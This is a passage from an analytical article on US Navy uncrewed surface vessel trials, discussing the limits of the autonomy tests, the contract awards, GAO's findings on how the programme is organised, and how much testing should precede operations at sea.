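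The limit of one input is more useful than a percentage of time in autonomous mode, because it means an operator ashore could not keep correcting the vessel. But someone aboard may still have touched the controls or restarted a pump.

The run was also much easier than the voyage the Navy wants. The requirement is for a vessel that can travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots with 25 tons of payload, in waves of up to about 8 feet. That voyage takes 100 hours. The minimum run was about 14 per cent of the distance, at an average speed of

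360 ÷ 26 ≈ 14 knots

A vessel could therefore pass this part of the trial without staying at 25 knots for long, or without running long enough to reveal a cooling fault that develops on the third day. The Navy may have tested speed and payload separately.

The COLREGs part is harder to assess because the published accounts do not give the number of encounters or how they were scored. In open water, a vessel might meet only a few others in 26 hours. Even after 20 encounters without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14 per cent (the 95 per cent upper bound, calculated as it was earlier for 150).

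Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic Technologies each won production contracts for ten vessels. Leidos, PacMar Technologies and Sea Machines met the terms of their prototype agreements and received $15 million each. Accounts differ on the seventh company, Birdon. Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (2026) reports that it completed the testing, while The Vanguard USA, citing USNI News, reports that it did not meet the requirements. The second account fits the payments better, because the Navy had promised $15 million to every company that completed the demonstrations and Birdon is not on the list of recipients. Birdon may have completed the testing without meeting every requirement.

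At least six vessels therefore met the Navy's terms, and the test alone did not decide which would go into production. Miller told reporters that the Navy chose "the optimal mix of autonomy performance, design, production schedule, and cost". Defense Daily's *Navy Awards Contracts To Three MUSV Phase One Trials Winners* puts a comma between "autonomy" and "performance", which would make them separate criteria. Either way, a vessel that passed the test could win with weaker autonomy if it was cheaper or available sooner.

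For the second phase, Miller has dropped the requirements for high speed and refuelling at sea to keep more companies in the competition. Testing could begin on 16 November 2026, and the Navy will assess proposals on a rolling basis over five years. There is no mention in the accounts of a lower standard for autonomy. But software has more time to react on a slower vessel, so passing the second phase would be weaker evidence that it would work on a faster one.

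### Who passes on the lessons

Finding a fault in one trial helps the rest of the fleet only if someone has the job of passing it on. Defense One (2026) reported in February that experiments with uncrewed vessels were continuing under at least three Navy commands. A team in one command could easily repeat a mistake already made in another.

GAO examined this problem in a classified report in March 2025 and released a public version in June 2026. It interviewed more than 200 defence and Navy officials and found that the Navy divided its requirements, budgets and purchasing among surface, undersea and air systems, although all three need similar sensors and software. Officials also told GAO that the lack of formal responsibilities for uncrewed systems caused inefficiency and confusion, a problem GAO had reported in 2022.

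The Navy itself identified some of the remedies in 2021, when it published a plan to organise the work around capabilities instead of individual platforms, but it had not made the change by March 2025. GAO blames this partly on turnover among senior leaders, and recommends managing uncrewed systems as a single portfolio with formal roles for everyone involved.

Later in 2025, the Navy put one executive in charge of buying these systems. Congress also repealed a 2021 law that had made a different official mainly responsible for buying autonomous technology. The new arrangement should make it easier for one office to require all trial teams to record their test configurations and report faults in the same way. The office will also work with a development centre that prepares tactics and training for the vessels.

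But the turnover continued. According to Military Times, on 5 August 2026 the Navy fired Rebecca Gassler, who had led its robotic and autonomous systems programme for eight months. Miller took over in an acting role that the Navy created the same day. GAO acknowledges that the reorganisation may address its recommendations, but it gathered its evidence before these changes, so its report cannot show whether they are working.

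### How much evidence to gather before sailing

People who want uncrewed vessels at sea sooner argue that the Navy cannot write good requirements without using the vessels at sea. Richards makes the best case for this, arguing that evaluation can establish whether a prototype meets a requirement, but only experience with the prototype can show whether the requirement was right. His example is USS Langley, the Navy's experimental aircraft carrier of the 1920s. The Navy had no complete theory of carrier warfare then, and Langley's crew worked out how to operate aircraft by trying different methods.

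Richards also cites a more recent exercise in which four uncrewed prototypes spent five months in the Pacific and covered 46,651 nautical miles, mostly under autonomous control. That averages nearly 11,700 miles per vessel, or about 3 knots over the whole period, so the vessels must have spent much of their time in port or moving slowly. The distance therefore matters less than the months sailors spent learning to use the prototypes alongside other ships.

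A long test may also produce evidence about an obsolete version of the software, because commercial software can change several times while one requirement passes through the Navy's approval process. Rylan Hamilton, chief executive of Blue Water Autonomy, told Defense One that the Navy needs to see vessels "operating every single day with the fleet". His company builds such vessels and has a commercial interest in their use, but daily use would reveal worn parts and awkward controls that a 26-hour demonstration could miss.

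Suppliers can now combine systems quickly. MarineLink's *SubSea Craft, NSI Demonstrate Autonomous Systems in Maritime Exercise* gives the companies' own account of an exercise off California in October 2026. After initial planning and design, they took less than 48 hours to integrate an uncrewed boat with underwater vehicles, test the combination and demonstrate simulated attacks. This is good evidence that the boat and underwater vehicles could work together, but 48 hours leaves little time to look for a rare fault, and repeated success in one exercise is a small sample.

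The best argument for gathering more evidence before sailing is that trials can endanger people who haven't agreed to take part, such as the rower on the Patapsco. Langley's aviators had at least joined the Navy and knew about the experiment, though some thought their captain's methods were dangerous. Rapid experiments can also miss rare but serious faults, especially if each software update restarts the count of encounters without a fault.

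Evidence can be slow to collect, though. In a 2021 law, Congress required the U.S. Navy to run machinery for 720 hours, or 30 days, before its planned large uncrewed vessel could enter formal development. The Navy ran one diesel generator for 100 hours of preliminary tests, then for 720 hours without human intervention or maintenance. NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024) announced the last milestone, on an engine system, that December, close to four years after the law. The engine results should also be useful to other programmes, since any uncrewed ship needs machinery that can run for weeks without attention. But a similar rule for every part of a vessel would make the Navy learn too slowly.

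GAO's work supports both sides to some extent. It recommends iterative development, in which a company repeatedly improves a product in response to users, and criticises programmes that lock in their requirements too early. But GAO describes leading companies as including validation in each cycle, so a team that skips the test rig to get to sea sooner is not following that model.

The two sides disagree more in general than they need to about a particular trial. Much of what the Navy wants to learn quickly, such as how sailors use a display or which sensors a mission needs, can be tested while putting few outsiders at risk. But a team should test changes to steering, collision avoidance and control authority on a rig and in closed water before a vessel goes near the public. Most of the precautions missing in Baltimore, such as a third person on the observation boat and a planned location,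 would have added little time to a 72-hour test.

More caution also makes sense once the Navy starts buying vessels in quantity. Defense Daily's *2028 Target for U.S. Navy to Receive 30 MUSVs* reports that Miller said in November 2026 he would deliver 30 medium vessels by 2028. If the first arrives at the end of September 2027 and the last at the end of 2028, the Navy will receive about two a month. If a design fault takes six months to appear at sea, it could by then affect about four vessels from the same builder, with six more still to be delivered.
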